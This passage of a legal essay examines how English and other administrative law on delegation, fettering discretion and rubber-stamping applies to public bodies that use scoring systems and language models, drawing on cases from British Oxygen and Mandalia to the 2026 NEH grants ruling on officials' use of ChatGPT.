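Delegation law appeals to claimants because it concerns who made the decision. Casale gives the example of a tool with 4.2 million decision points that Durham police used to predict reoffending. A court could hardly trace one person's result through all of them to find out whether an improper factor had contributed to it. But it could decide whether the police were entitled to leave the decision to a tool without examining how the tool worked.

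Strictly, delegation transfers legal responsibility, which a machine can't bear. Under the Carltona principle, the minister remains responsible for decisions that officials make on the minister's behalf, so Casale proposes treating the use of software as a case of that principle, with the same limits. After *Adams*, she argues, a court could let systems make minor decisions but not grave ones, such as scoring people for their risk of reoffending. The requirement that an official be senior enough would become a requirement that the system be good enough, although a court might intervene only if no reasonable minister would have trusted it.

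The chain of accountability would also have to stay intact. In *Bourgass* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that prison authorities couldn't use the Secretary of State's power to keep a prisoner in segregation for more than 72 hours, because the power existed so that someone outside the prison would check on the prisoner. By the same reasoning, a private supplier's system might be too far removed from the minister to act in the minister's place.

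Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, shares the aim of keeping officials responsible, but thinks English law has become too permissive to achieve it. His first reason is that the courts focus on the final decision. In *New College London*, foreign students needed a college's confirmation that it had accepted them to get permission to enter the UK. The Supreme Court held that the Home Secretary hadn't delegated her power to the colleges, because her officials kept "the last word" and refused a significant number of students who had the confirmation. The confirmation was strong but not conclusive evidence. An algorithm's recommendation can easily be described the same way, even if the official who receives it lacks the time or knowledge to check it. By contrast, a fully automated system needs authority to make the final decision,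 however carefully the agency designed it.

Butler also criticises courts for usually treating a power as either wholly delegable or not delegable at all. For example, no one person could decide 40,000 applications, so a court finds delegation inevitable and allows it for the whole power. The authority can then delegate important choices that a senior person would have had time to make. Butler prefers the distinction between policy and its execution in *Noon v Matthews*.

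He also finds the Carltona principle too loose inside government and too strict outside it. If an authority may delegate a power to its staff, a court will question its choice of delegate only if that choice was irrational. The principle doesn't allow a private developer to use the power at all. An agency can avoid this restriction by buying a developer's system and having one of its own officials approve the output. The approval satisfies the law, but the choices the developer built into the system receive no legal scrutiny.

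Butler is more convincing than Casale on the gravity of decisions. In *Adams*, gravity only reinforced the statute's wording, and the court did not overrule *Skinner*. In that 1960s case, the Home Secretary did not have to approve the police's breath-testing device personally, although an inaccurate device could lead to the arrest of sober drivers. If a minister may leave the approval of that device to officials, it is hard to see why a minister would have to choose an AI model personally. Gravity is also hard to assess when software does a small injustice to each of many thousands of people.

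Casale's proposal also has a tactical problem. The Carltona principle allows officials to exercise a minister's powers, so a claimant who asks a court to apply it to software accepts that software can act in an official's place. The claimant must then rely on limits that English judges seldom enforce strictly. It would be safer to argue first, drawing on Sales's doubt, that the principle does not cover software, and to argue about the limits only if that fails.

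Butler's most useful suggestion is that senior officials should make the important design choices themselves. Suppose that 16,000 of the debt-waiver office's applicants face undue hardship and 24,000 don't. With a low threshold for granting waivers, a scoring system wrongly refuses 1,600 people in hardship and wrongly grants waivers to 4,800 others. With a higher threshold, it wrongly refuses 4,000 and wrongly grants 1,200. The higher threshold makes 5,200 mistakes instead of 6,400, so a programmer who wanted the most accurate system would choose it. But it also refuses 2,400 more people in hardship. The director can't read 40,000 files, but she could choose the threshold herself by deciding which kind of error is worse.

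With ordinary officials, that trade-off is spread across thousands of separate judgments, and nobody sees it as one choice. But English courts could require the director to make it only if they looked beyond the final decision, divided powers into parts and gave gravity more weight. Butler calls this "a tall order for judicial development alone" and thinks legislation may be necessary.

### An AI system beside a human delegate

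Not all the factors that courts apply to human delegates favour a human over an AI system. An AI system can't answer questions in Parliament, but junior officials rarely do so either, because their minister answers for them. The difference matters more inside the department, where a manager can ask an official to explain her thinking and can warn or dismiss her, and she knows this while she works. An AI system has no job or reputation to lose, although the manager can correct or withdraw it, which may prevent the next mistake.

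A court can also hear an official's evidence on oath. The judges in *Pintarich* knew what Celantano had concluded because he told them and had made notes of his calls. A language model can produce an account of its decision on request, but it can't commit perjury, so a court would need some other reason to believe it. But human evidence has gaps too. Celantano couldn't explain how the crucial sentence had got into his letter, and by the time of the trial he had no independent memory of his conversation with Pintarich. A good log would have shown which template he chose and what he typed. Sales lists such an audit trail as a benefit of automation, provided someone designs the system to keep one.

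When judges ask whether a human delegate is suitable, they rely on rough signs of ability, such as the two immigration inspectors' 22 and 24 years of experience in *Oladehinde*. An office can examine an AI system much more directly. It can run several thousand old applications through the system before using it on live ones. It can also change one fact in a file, such as the applicant's age, and run it again to see whether the answer changes. That test would be less reliable with an official, who would remember the file.

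Ten officials will probably have different blind spots, but a single AI system will apply the same one to every file. If it wrongly assesses a type of household that makes up 2% of applications, it will mishandle 800 applications a year. Such a mistake is easier to spot than ten scattered ones, and a single correction may fix it for everyone. Until then, an affected applicant has no chance of reaching a more perceptive official.

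A director who authorises an official can expect the same person to be in the post months later. A supplier may replace the model behind its service, and the office's test results would then describe a system it no longer uses. The law of delegation assumes that the authority chooses its delegate, but here a company would be changing the delegate without the authority's agreement. The company also has commercial interests, which weakens the argument that algorithms are free of self-interest. None of this would excuse the office, because a public authority remains accountable for an automated system that a private company supplies, as *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* points out.

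Some statutes give a power to a particular decision-maker for reasons that an AI system can't meet by performing well. Butler's example is a medical officer of health, who holds powers because of his or her qualifications. An AI system might diagnose better than the officer, but it would not be the qualified person whom the legislature chose. The 40,000 applications show that the director needs help, but she could get it from more officials as well as from software, so the number of applications doesn't settle the matter either.

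### When help becomes the decision

Courts will often have to decide whether an AI system helped an official make a decision or made it for her. The answer depends more on how much the system leaves for her to decide, and whether she has the means to decide it, than on what the office calls the system's output.

If an official reads a score of 43 out of 100 alongside the applicant's letter and bank statements, the score is only one piece of evidence. But if the office refuses everyone who scores below 30 without opening their files, the system has decided those cases, under a rule made by whoever chose the cutoff. The majority in *Davis* took the same view of officials who closed requests before the minister saw them.

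A score can shape the result even when an official opens the file. Casale argues that nobody can adopt an opaque system's weightings the way the Audit Commission adopted the inspectorate's transparent ones, so an official who relied on the system's output would have to reach her own decision in parallel. That would take up most of the time the office hoped to save. Testing might show that the scores are usually right, but the official still wouldn't know why this applicant got 43.

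An official who acts on a system's recommendation may keep the final decision but delegate an earlier one. Suppose a system finds no undue hardship, and the official accepts the finding and refuses the waiver. Under *New College London*, she probably hasn't delegated anything, because she had the last word. But Casale points to English cases in which a power or duty depended on a preliminary question that the authority also had to answer itself. In one, the body that had to provide accommodation for Romani people also had to determine who was Romani. Undue hardship is a preliminary question of this kind, so on this view the system made a decision that belonged to the office, even though an official made the final one.

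Sales suggests that automated help could be lawful if the human decision-maker exercises meaningful oversight, has the authority and competence to change the result, and has considered all the relevant data. An official with 24 minutes per application might meet these conditions in a simple case, but an official with four minutes could hardly do so.

When an AI system drafts a decision, much depends on what the official reads before signing it. Ministers have long signed letters that their officials wrote, but whoever writes a draft also selects the facts. If a language model leaves out that the applicant's mother moved in after a stroke, the draft may still be clear and well reasoned. An official who has read the file first will notice the omission, and the draft only saves her the work of writing. An official who reads only the draft can correct its logic and grammar, but she won't know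 about the mother and so can't take her into account.

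## The rule against fettering discretion

Fettering a discretion means binding it in advance, by a rigid policy or a commitment, so that nobody considers individual cases. An official who does this misuses her discretion even if she decides every case herself.

An authority may have a policy, and it fetters its discretion only if it refuses to consider exceptions. If the law requires an authority to pay everyone over 18, a program that makes those payments doesn't fetter the authority's discretion, because it has none. An authority can fetter its discretion with a policy that is entirely its own. This distinguishes fettering from dictation, where an authority follows someone else's view, as the minister in *Lavender* did.

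### Grants for gas cylinders

The leading English case is *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970). A 1966 Act provided that the Board of Trade "may" make grants to businesses for new plant. The grants were normally 20% of the cost. British Oxygen spent over £4 million in three years on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, but the Board had a rule against grants for items costing less than £25. If the cylinders otherwise qualified, that rule cost the company more than £800,000. The company argued that the Board couldn't bind itself in this way.

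The company relied on a 1919 judgment that distinguished an authority that tells an applicant its policy but hears him in case his application is exceptional from one that resolves not to hear applications of a certain kind at all. Lord Reid, with whom three of the other four judges in the House of Lords agreed, accepted the distinction but saw no great difference between a policy and a rule. He said that a ministry that has dealt with many similar applications will almost certainly have a policy "so precise that it could well be called a rule", and that it may keep that policy if it is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". Listening doesn't require an oral hearing. The Board's officials had carefully considered everything the company sent them, so the £25 rule stood.

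Someone with "something new to say" might argue that her case is unlike those the policy was written for, or that the policy is wrong. Lord Reid thought an authority might sometimes have to listen to a substantial argument for a change of policy. Viscount Dilhorne agreed with the result but found it "somewhat pointless and a waste of time" to consider applications that were bound to fail under the policy. His doubt makes sense for cylinders, because an exceptional one is hard to imagine, but much less sense for hardship, which people suffer in ways that no policy can list.

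The 1966 Act also gave the Board unusual freedom. Lord Reid could find nothing in it about which eligible businesses should receive grants. The debt-waiver office has less freedom, since Parliament told it to look for undue hardship. If it refused everyone with an income above £30,000, it would risk both fettering its discretion and replacing Parliament's test with its own.

### Why consistency doesn't contradict the rule

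English courts once strongly emphasised the individual case. Sales quotes a judgment from the early 1960s that forbids an authority to "pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases". He also describes growing acceptance that consistent policies make government fairer and more predictable, as long as they allow for unusual cases. Two Supreme Court judgments show the extent of this change.

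*Lumba* (2011) concerned foreign nationals whom the Home Office detained after their prison sentences ended, while it arranged to deport them. The UK Constitutional Law Association's *Lumba v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011) explains that officials were following an unpublished policy inconsistent with the published one. Mental Health Law Online's *Lumba (WL) v SSHD* describes the unpublished policy as a near-blanket ban on release. The Court held the detention unlawful but awarded only one pound in damages, because officials could have detained the men under the published policy anyway.

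In *Mandalia v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2015), an Indian student in the UK applied to extend his visa to study accountancy. Mr Mandalia had to show that he had held £5,400 for 28 consecutive days, but the bank statement he sent, numbered sheet 64, covered only 22. His balance never fell below £11,000 during those 22 days. The UK Border Agency had instructed its caseworkers to request bank statements "missing from a series" and to give applicants the benefit of the doubt about whether further evidence existed. It nevertheless refused him without asking for the earlier sheets, which would have shown that he had the money on the other six days too.

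The Court held unanimously that the agency had acted unlawfully by not following its own instruction. Mr Mandalia hadn't known about the instruction, so he couldn't say that he had relied on it. Lord Wilson therefore based his right to have it followed on a separate principle of good administration, under which public bodies should deal with people straightforwardly and consistently. Public Law for Everyone's *Mandalia v Home Secretary* (2015) welcomed this as the Supreme Court's clearest separation so far between a right to consistent treatment and a right based on legitimate expectations.

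In *Lumba*, Lord Dyson said that a policy must not be so rigid that it fetters discretion, and that a decision-maker must follow a published policy unless there are good reasons not to. These rules are compatible because unforeseen circumstances may be a good reason to depart from a policy. Suppose the debt-waiver office has a policy of waiving debts when essentials take up more than 90% of a household's income. An applicant at 93% can insist on a waiver unless the office has a good reason to depart from the policy, such as hidden savings. An applicant at 80% whose mother has just moved in after a stroke has no right to a waiver, but she can insist that someone consider whether this justifies an exception.

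The legal right to consistency is limited. Sales notes that the Supreme Court regards equal treatment as generally desirable, but not as a free-standing principle of administrative law. The government may also abandon a policy in good faith, though it may first have to hear from the people who stand to lose from the change.

Still, consistency is a good reason to use software. No official could check a decision against 40,000 others, and Sales wants courts to take into account that automated systems can help an authority apply its policy evenly.

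### Thresholds and cut-offs

A fixed-rule system can't take new arguments into account. Suppose the office programs one to waive debts below £500 for people with incomes below £15,000, and to refuse everyone else. Nothing an applicant writes in a letter can affect the result. This arrangement fails even Lord Reid's undemanding test, unless the letter also reaches a person who may depart from the rule. If it does, the program is only an efficient way of applying a policy, and *British Oxygen* allows the policy to be very precise.

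A scoring system fetters discretion at its cut-off. If the office refuses everyone who scores below 30 and sends the other files to officials, no open-minded official reads the file of an applicant who scores 29. The cut-off works like the £25 rule, except that British Oxygen knew what the rule measured and could argue about it, while this applicant doesn't know which fact kept her score below 30. She also can't improve her score by mentioning something the system has no data about.

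Oswald (2018), in *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector*, gave an early account of this problem. Her main example is the Durham police's reoffending tool, which used only the local force's records and so lacked information from neighbouring forces or about matters such as an offender's family circumstances. Oswald argues that officers must be free to weigh such information, and that their managers must expect them to. Adding more data wouldn't solve the problem, because family relationships lose something when programmers turn them into data, and because someone will always have a relevant circumstance that the system wasn't trained to consider. She would keep algorithms out of discretionary decisions if they prevent people from assessing "un-thought of" factors.

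Oswald also warns that a system may predict something other than what the decision-maker needs to know. A dental school might use a formula that accurately predicts which applicants will struggle, yet still have good reason to admit one of them if its policy is to help people from deprived backgrounds. Similarly, a system might predict perfectly which debtors will repay without identifying those who would suffer undue hardship by repaying.

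Her way of sorting the legal faults is less convincing. She suggests that staff who rely unthinkingly on an algorithm may be fettering their discretion if the public body built it, and delegating unlawfully if an outsider did. But a cut-off is equally rigid whoever wrote the code, and a language model built by the public body could still be making the body's decisions. It seems more useful to ask how much choice the system rules out and how much it exercises.

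Cobbe's *Administrative law and the machines of government* (2019) began by observing that nobody clearly understood how English administrative law would apply to machine learning. Sales cites it when he says that courts may find automated systems inappropriate where officials are likely to need to make exceptions. He also suggests that the rule against fettering may limit AI to a supporting role, such as raising "red flags" for a person to consider in more detail.

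The rule on its own probably doesn't require a person to decide every case. Lord Reid let the Board apply its policy to every ordinary application, and the policy is no more rigid when a program applies it, provided that unusual cases reach someone who can make an exception. The limits on subdelegation are the stronger reason for having a person decide the ordinary cases too.

### The language model's trade-off

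A language model is much harder to criticise as rigid, because it can respond to the mother's stroke even though nobody at the office foresaw it. If the only test is whether new information can change the result, the model may do better than a hurried official.

Lord Reid required the authority to listen. When the office answers a fettering claim by saying that its model considered the applicant's letter, it treats the model's consideration as its own. It needs legal authority to do that, and Sales doubts that an ordinary power to delegate provides it. The defence to the fettering claim therefore supports the objection that the office has unlawfully subdelegated its discretion. A fixed threshold raises less of a subdelegation problem because a person chose the number, whereas an office that lets a model respond freely to each applicant hands over more of its discretion.

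Suppose the office's prompt, the written instructions it gives the model, requires the model to refuse anyone with savings above £2,000. The director has made the important choice, but the office will refuse an applicant who has put aside £2,500 for her husband's funeral without considering why she has the money. If the office removes the limit and asks only whether recovery would cause undue hardship, the model can take the funeral into account, but it will also decide how heavily savings should count against everyone else. If the office tells the model to apply the limit except in exceptional circumstances, the model will have to decide what is exceptional. In *Davis*, the Australian High Court did not allow even human officials to decide that in the minister's place.

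A better compromise is to have the model apply the policy to ordinary files and refer any others to an official. The model still judges which files are ordinary, so the trade-off remains, but that judgment matters less, especially if the office tells the model to refer doubtful files and has officials check a sample of the rest. Parliament could deal with the subdelegation objection by authorising the model to decide, but the office would still have to avoid fettering discretion. Other legislatures have barred the automation of discretion.

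A model can't do much for an applicant who objects to the policy itself. Suppose she argues that the £2,000 limit is out of date because funerals have become more expensive. The model might make an exception in her case, but it has no authority to change the limit for everyone, so someone who does have that authority needs to see her argument.

### Whether a prompt is a policy

The instruction in *Mandalia* was an internal document that took caseworkers through 19 steps. A prompt instructing a language model to count care costs as essential spending serves much the same purpose, so there seems little reason for a court to treat it differently. Applicants could then insist that the office follow its prompt.

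In *Mandalia*, the UK Supreme Court held that the meaning of a policy is a question of law, which a court decides without deferring to the department that wrote it. A court would presumably give a model's interpretation no more deference than a minister's. If the model misread "care costs" as covering only professional carers, the office would have departed from its own policy, even though nobody there had chosen to.

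Numerical weightings are harder to classify as policies. If the director decides that rent arrears should count twice as much as credit-card debt, she has made a policy. But when a scoring system learns the same weighting from old files, nobody has adopted it, and it looks more like an official's unconscious habit. It is harder to say that nobody adopted the weighting once the office discovers it in a test and keeps using the system.

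English law doesn't require authorities to publish all their policies. According to the Law Gazette's *Damages*, a summary of *Lumba*, they must publish what people need to know to make informed and meaningful representations before a decision. An authority can hardly claim to listen to people who don't know what they need to address. A New Law Journal report of *Mayaya*, another 2011 case, connects the publication requirement with fettering: a person must know what the policy entails and be able to make submissions about how it applies to her.

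By this standard, the office would not have to publish most of its prompt. An applicant needs to know that savings above £2,000 usually lead to a refusal and that the office makes exceptions, but she doesn't need the instructions about the letter's layout. Publishing a cut-off score of 30 wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't interpret it without knowing what lowers a score.

A prompt that contradicts the published policy is more serious. Suppose the office promises on its website to consider care costs, but instructs the model in the prompt to ignore them unless there are receipts. That would be a secret policy like the one in *Lumba*, and the office couldn't rely on it to justify a refusal. Home Office officials had to adopt and circulate their secret policy, whereas one employee in the debt-waiver office could create one by adding a sentence to the prompt. The supplier may also have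 given the model instructions that the office has never seen and so can't compare with its policy.

### An exception route for 1,200 people

Suppose 3% of the office's applicants, or 1,200 people a year, have circumstances that its system doesn't represent. One is caring for her mother. Another earns a good salary, but his former partner controls the account it goes into. They won't all deserve a waiver, but the office has to be willing to consider what is unusual about each case.

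If the office knew about these people and allowed no exceptions, someone might challenge the whole scheme. Sales describes a 2021 Supreme Court judgment on when a policy is itself unlawful. A policy is unlawful, for example, if its requirements make it clear from the outset that the authority will deal unlawfully with "a material and identifiable number of cases". A group of 1,200 people a year would seem to qualify. But the Court didn't want judges to carry out statistical exercises to decide whether a scheme's risk of unfairness is too great. Claimants would therefore have a better chance if they showed that the system's design left no room for their circumstances than if they showed that it often made mistakes.

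The easiest exception route to set up is a sentence at the end of the refusal letter inviting people to ask for a review. If a quarter of the 1,200 do so, officials will look at 300 cases and the other 900 automatic refusals will stand. The applicant who cares for her mother doesn't know that the system has no field for care costs, so she has no reason to think a review would help. She may assume that the office took those costs into account and still refused her.

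Mr Mandalia's case shows how such a route can fail. The 43-page application form didn't mention the 28-day requirement, although it referred applicants to the rules and guidance that did. The agency accepted that its help leaflet didn't mention the requirement either. Mr Mandalia represented himself at his first appeal and lost. The Home Office's representative should have told the tribunal about the instruction on missing evidence, but didn't. Mr Mandalia could use the instruction only after he found a specialist adviser who knew of it, and he won three and a half years after the refusal. The instruction itself was well designed, because it required caseworkers to contact applicants without waiting to be asked. British Oxygen, by contrast, began writing to the Board three months before the Act came into force and could afford to take its argument to the House of Lords.

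Data protection law has a similar weakness. As *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* explains, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain solely automated decisions the right to get human intervention and contest the result. It also requires organisations to tell these people that the decision-making is automated. This helps, but someone who knows that a computer decided her case may still not know what it left out.

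A route that people have to ask for might still be lawful, because Lord Reid required authorities to be willing to listen, but not to seek out people with something to say. The office's case is much weaker if the applicant described her mother's stroke in the letter she sent with her application, because she had then said something new and the office had set up its process so that no one would read it.

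The office should therefore look for unusual cases itself. It could put an open question on the form, such as whether anything else makes repayment difficult. A language model could then read the answers and letters and refer unusual ones to an official. The official would need authority to depart from the policy and enough time to do so properly. She should also see the original letter, not just a summary. If several applicants describe the same problem, someone should consider changing the policy.

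The office has enough staff to do this. Suppose the model cautiously refers 4,000 files. Giving each the usual 24 minutes would take 1,600 hours, a year's work for one official. If all 1,200 unusual cases were among them and each got a further hour and a half, that would add 1,800 hours. In total, the work would occupy just over two of the office's ten officials for a year.

The office would also have to measure how many unusual cases the model misses. It could take 200 old files, add to each an unforeseen fact that senior officials agree deserves attention, and count how many the model refers. If it refers 150, it has missed a quarter. At that rate it would miss 300 of the 1,200 people each year, so people would still need a way to ask for a review.

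### Whether people listen any better

Human officials apply policies mechanically too. *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* lists other human failings, including hunches, prejudice, inconsistency and moods that depend on a football team's results. The caseworker in *Mandalia* was explicitly allowed to be flexible but still refused a man who had more than twice the money he needed. Lord Wilson observed that the points-based immigration system had largely relieved caseworkers of having to consider discretion. He had reservations about this, but put them aside because Parliament could have disapproved the rules and hadn't. An office that fetters its own discretion can't claim that kind of endorsement from Parliament.

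The comparison is no defence in court, because the rule against fettering was made for people and applies to them. Oswald denies that administrative law would hold algorithms to a higher standard, and argues for a standard adapted to how algorithm-assisted decisions work. People also have options that a fixed-rule program lacks. For example, a caseworker unsure whether evidence existed could ask a manager, as the agency's instruction required.

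The comparison is much stronger as an argument about policy. Suppose officials with 24 minutes per file notice 40% of the unusual cases, while the language model in the test refers 75%. The officials would find 480 of the 1,200 people. The model would refer 900 to an official, who would then consider their circumstances. A threshold with no exception route would find none of them, however careless the officials it replaced had been.

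## When a human signature is not a human decision

An exception route only helps applicants if the official who decides the exception makes up her own mind. An official acts under dictation when she decides as someone else directs instead of using her own judgment, for example by signing a recommendation she thinks is wrong because her manager insists. She rubber-stamps a decision when she formally approves it without considering it. If she signs forty recommendations in one morning without opening the files, she has rubber-stamped them, even if nobody pressured her. In both cases the right person's name is on the letter, so the decision appears to comply with the limits on subdelegation.

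Taking advice is lawful, and so is agreeing with it nearly every time. The legal problem arises when the advice decides the case regardless of what else is in the file. In *H Lavender and Son v Minister of Housing* (1970), a company wanted to dig sand and gravel on good farmland in Surrey. After a local inquiry, the housing minister dismissed its planning appeal. He explained in his letter that he released such land for mineral working only if the agriculture minister did not object, and that the agriculture minister still objected.

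The High Court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had let the agriculture minister's objection decide the appeal. Parliament had made the housing minister responsible for planning appeals and had given the agriculture minister no part in them. The housing minister was free to consult his colleague and to have a policy of protecting farmland.

The company could prove its case because the minister had put his reasoning in the letter. If he had written that he had weighed everything and found the farming objection persuasive, a challenge would have been much harder, even if he had made the decision the same way.

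An official's managers can give a language model's recommendations the force of an order, even though the model itself can't threaten her. For example, the debt-waiver office might let officials accept a recommendation with one click but require a written justification and a supervisor's approval to reject one. Each official would formally be free to disagree, but in practice the office would have come close to the housing minister's policy.

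### "The one who decides must hear"

In the 1930s the US Secretary of Agriculture set maximum fees for the firms that bought and sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The firms sued, alleging that he had neither heard nor read the evidence and had relied on what his staff told him. A lower court struck out those allegations, but the Supreme Court restored them in *Morgan v United States* (1936). The statute required a "full hearing", and Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear". The Secretary's staff could still take, sift and analyse the evidence, but he had to consider and appraise it himself before he decided.

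The Secretary, Henry Wallace, then had to answer questions about what he had done. The transcript of the evidence ran to about 10,000 pages. He had dipped into it, taken the firms' briefs and the transcript of the oral argument home to read, and discussed the case with his officials. He said the order represented his "own independent reactions" to their findings. That is an honest description of how busy people decide, and it is hard to say whether it made the decision his own. The Supreme Court overturned the order in 1938 on the separate ground that the firms had never had a fair chance to learn and answer the department's case.

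The department made a new order, and the firms questioned the Secretary again. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against such questioning, and Justice Frankfurter wrote that the Secretary should never have had to undergo it. Litigants can't question a judge about how carefully he read the papers, and the Court thought administrators deserved the same respect. In 1971 it allowed exceptions, such as when there is a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

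American law therefore forbids officials to sign without considering the evidence, but usually stops anyone from asking them whether they considered it. The 1941 rule is reasonable, because without it every disappointed applicant could demand to question the Secretary, who would have little time left to read transcripts. But the rule also protects an agency whose officials read nothing, as long as its file contains a plausible explanation. English claimants face much the same difficulty, because judges on judicial review seldom hear witnesses.

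### What system logs change

A paper file shows a signature and a date. Software can also record when an official opened the application, which documents she looked at, whether she changed the draft and when she approved it. A claimant with those records doesn't need to ask what the official was thinking. If she approved 300 refusals in an afternoon and never opened a bank statement, that is enough evidence that she didn't make the decisions herself.

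Private insurance provides an example. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, ProPublica (2023) used the American insurer's internal records to examine a system that matched claims against a list of approved treatments. Doctors signed off the resulting refusals in batches. Over two months they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to decide a claim on its merits.

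Logs are stronger evidence that nobody considered a case than that somebody did, because a file can stay open on the screen while the official does something else. Once an office knows that judges look at these times, it may introduce a four-minute timer and change nothing else. A quick approval isn't always suspicious, since an experienced official can properly decide some applications in twenty seconds. A claimant may also never see the log, because the agency holds it and may have deleted it or never switched it on.

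### The humanities grants case

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars, writers and institutions. On 7 May 2026 a federal judge in New York held that the cancellations were unlawful (McMahon 2026, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*). The opinion describes in unusual detail how officials can use a language model to make decisions in bulk.

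Congress gave the NEH's chairperson the power to award grants, but the chairperson must normally wait for an expert council's recommendation. Cancellations were very rare. An official with about two decades at the agency could remember only "a couple", and the examples he recalled involved grantees who had broken their grant terms.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end programmes connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated the grants awarded under President Biden for their connection to DEI and similar subjects. In March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit in the Executive Office of the President, took over the review. Neither had worked in government before that year, and neither had administered grants. They relied on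 the short project descriptions in a spreadsheet and didn't read the applications.

Fox used ChatGPT to look for further grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had marked "N/A". He pasted in each description with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a yes or no with an explanation, all in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

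ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of the surviving laws of classical Rome, and the digitisation of old Boston Pops concerts. It also said yes to a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no to a reading programme for veterans in West Texas, because that one "focuses on veterans". Fox copied the explanations word for word into the spreadsheets that the two men used to choose which grants to cancel. The government couldn't identify any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation.

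The NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, didn't know that anyone had used ChatGPT. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that funding should continue wherever the spreadsheet showed no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and only about 40 of the Biden-era grants survived. DOGE staff drafted the cancellation notices and sent them from addresses outside the agency's email system. The notices carried McDonald's typed signature, which he hadn't typed himself.

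McDonald later testified that he had been "the final decider". McMahon's opinion calls his name on the notices "a fig leaf" and gives his testimony no weight, since his own email contradicted it and he couldn't explain why some grants had survived and others hadn't.

The case involved both dictation and rubber-stamping, at different levels. McDonald acted under dictation. He had looked at some of the explanations and thought they were wrong, but he gave way to people who had no right to overrule him. Fox rubber-stamped ChatGPT's output without being under any such pressure from it.

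#### What the court held

McMahon found for the grant holders on three grounds. One was that DOGE's staff had no statutory authority to select grants for cancellation or to cancel them. Congress had given authority over the grants to the chairperson, and the president's orders gave DOGE only an advisory role. The orders couldn't have given DOGE more, because a president can't transfer by order a power that Congress has given to someone else.

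The finding was about the authority of Fox, Cavanaugh and DOGE. The judge didn't hold that ChatGPT lacked authority, or that an agency may not use it to help choose which grants to cancel. If McDonald had typed the same question himself and accepted the answers, the finding wouldn't have applied to him. He might still have lost on another point, since the judge saw nothing in the statute that let anyone cancel grants in bulk for ideological reasons.

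The cancellations also violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. The government had penalised grant holders for views it associated with DEI, and had treated other grants as suspect because they dated from the Biden administration. Finally, the cancellations violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. Fox had searched the descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and ChatGPT had given a project's focus on Black, Jewish or female subjects as the reason for many of its answers.

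The government argued that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that DOGE had chosen it, written the question and adopted the answers. AI-generated classifications are the government's own "for constitutional purposes" once it uses them in its official actions.

That principle should be useful well beyond this case, because it stops an agency from blaming its software for discrimination. It contrasts with *Pintarich*, where the Australian tax office was not bound by a computer-generated letter because no official had reached a decision. But the principle doesn't settle who may decide. An agency could even use it to argue that, if the model's output is the agency's own, the agency hasn't delegated anything.

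The grant holders also claimed that the government had cancelled their grants without considering them individually, in violation of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual statute for challenging federal agencies. Of their claims, this is the closest to the debt-waiver office's problem. The judge didn't decide it, because the other grounds were enough and it was unclear whether the court had jurisdiction over it. The opinion therefore leaves open whether an official with full authority acts unlawfully by adopting a model's answers without reading them.

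#### How the grant holders proved it

In July 2025, before the grant holders had seen the government's internal documents, the same judge thought they would probably win their free speech claim but hadn't shown that they were likely to win their claim that DOGE lacked authority. At that stage the court had official-looking notices with the acting chair's name on them.

The government first produced 27 documents as the complete record of its decision. None of them showed who had chosen the grants or mentioned ChatGPT. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a history of the case, the judge ordered the government in December to hand over material from DOGE and other bodies, and to let the plaintiffs question NEH officials and DOGE staff under oath. The government produced about 3,700 more documents in January 2026. It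 withheld another 96 as privileged until the judge ordered it to produce them.

The plaintiffs did find out how the officials had decided, despite the 1941 *Morgan* ruling, but only because the first record was so obviously incomplete. They also had the backing of national organisations and several law firms. Someone who is refused relief from a £300 debt by the debt-waiver office is unlikely to get that far. Some evidence was still lost, because the officials had used the messaging app Signal with messages set to delete automatically. McMahon imposed no sanctions, since the plaintiffs had won without the messages and hadn't proved that anyone meant to deprive them of evidence.

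DOGE's crude method helped the grant holders in one way, because treating them all the same allowed the judge to certify a class action and rule on the lawfulness of all the cancellations together. She permanently barred the government from giving effect to the cancellations and ordered it to withdraw the notices, but didn't order any immediate payment.

The government appealed to the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026. In August the judge ordered 2.5% of the grant money to be set aside for possible lawyers' fees. The plaintiffs had asked for 15%. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing on 27 August, so the appeals court may overturn some or all of the ruling.

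### Whether a score can be the decision

The EU's Court of Justice has gone further in looking past the formal decision-maker. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German company that rates how likely people are to repay their debts. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

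In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the company that produced the score would not have to explain it to the applicant, and the lender would not know enough to explain it.

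The same reasoning could apply to the debt-waiver office if its officials refused nearly everyone with a low hardship score. The score would then count as the decision, even though an official signed every letter. It is unclear how strongly an official must rely on a score before it counts as the decision. The judgment doesn't bind British courts, because it came after the UK left the EU, but they may take it into account.

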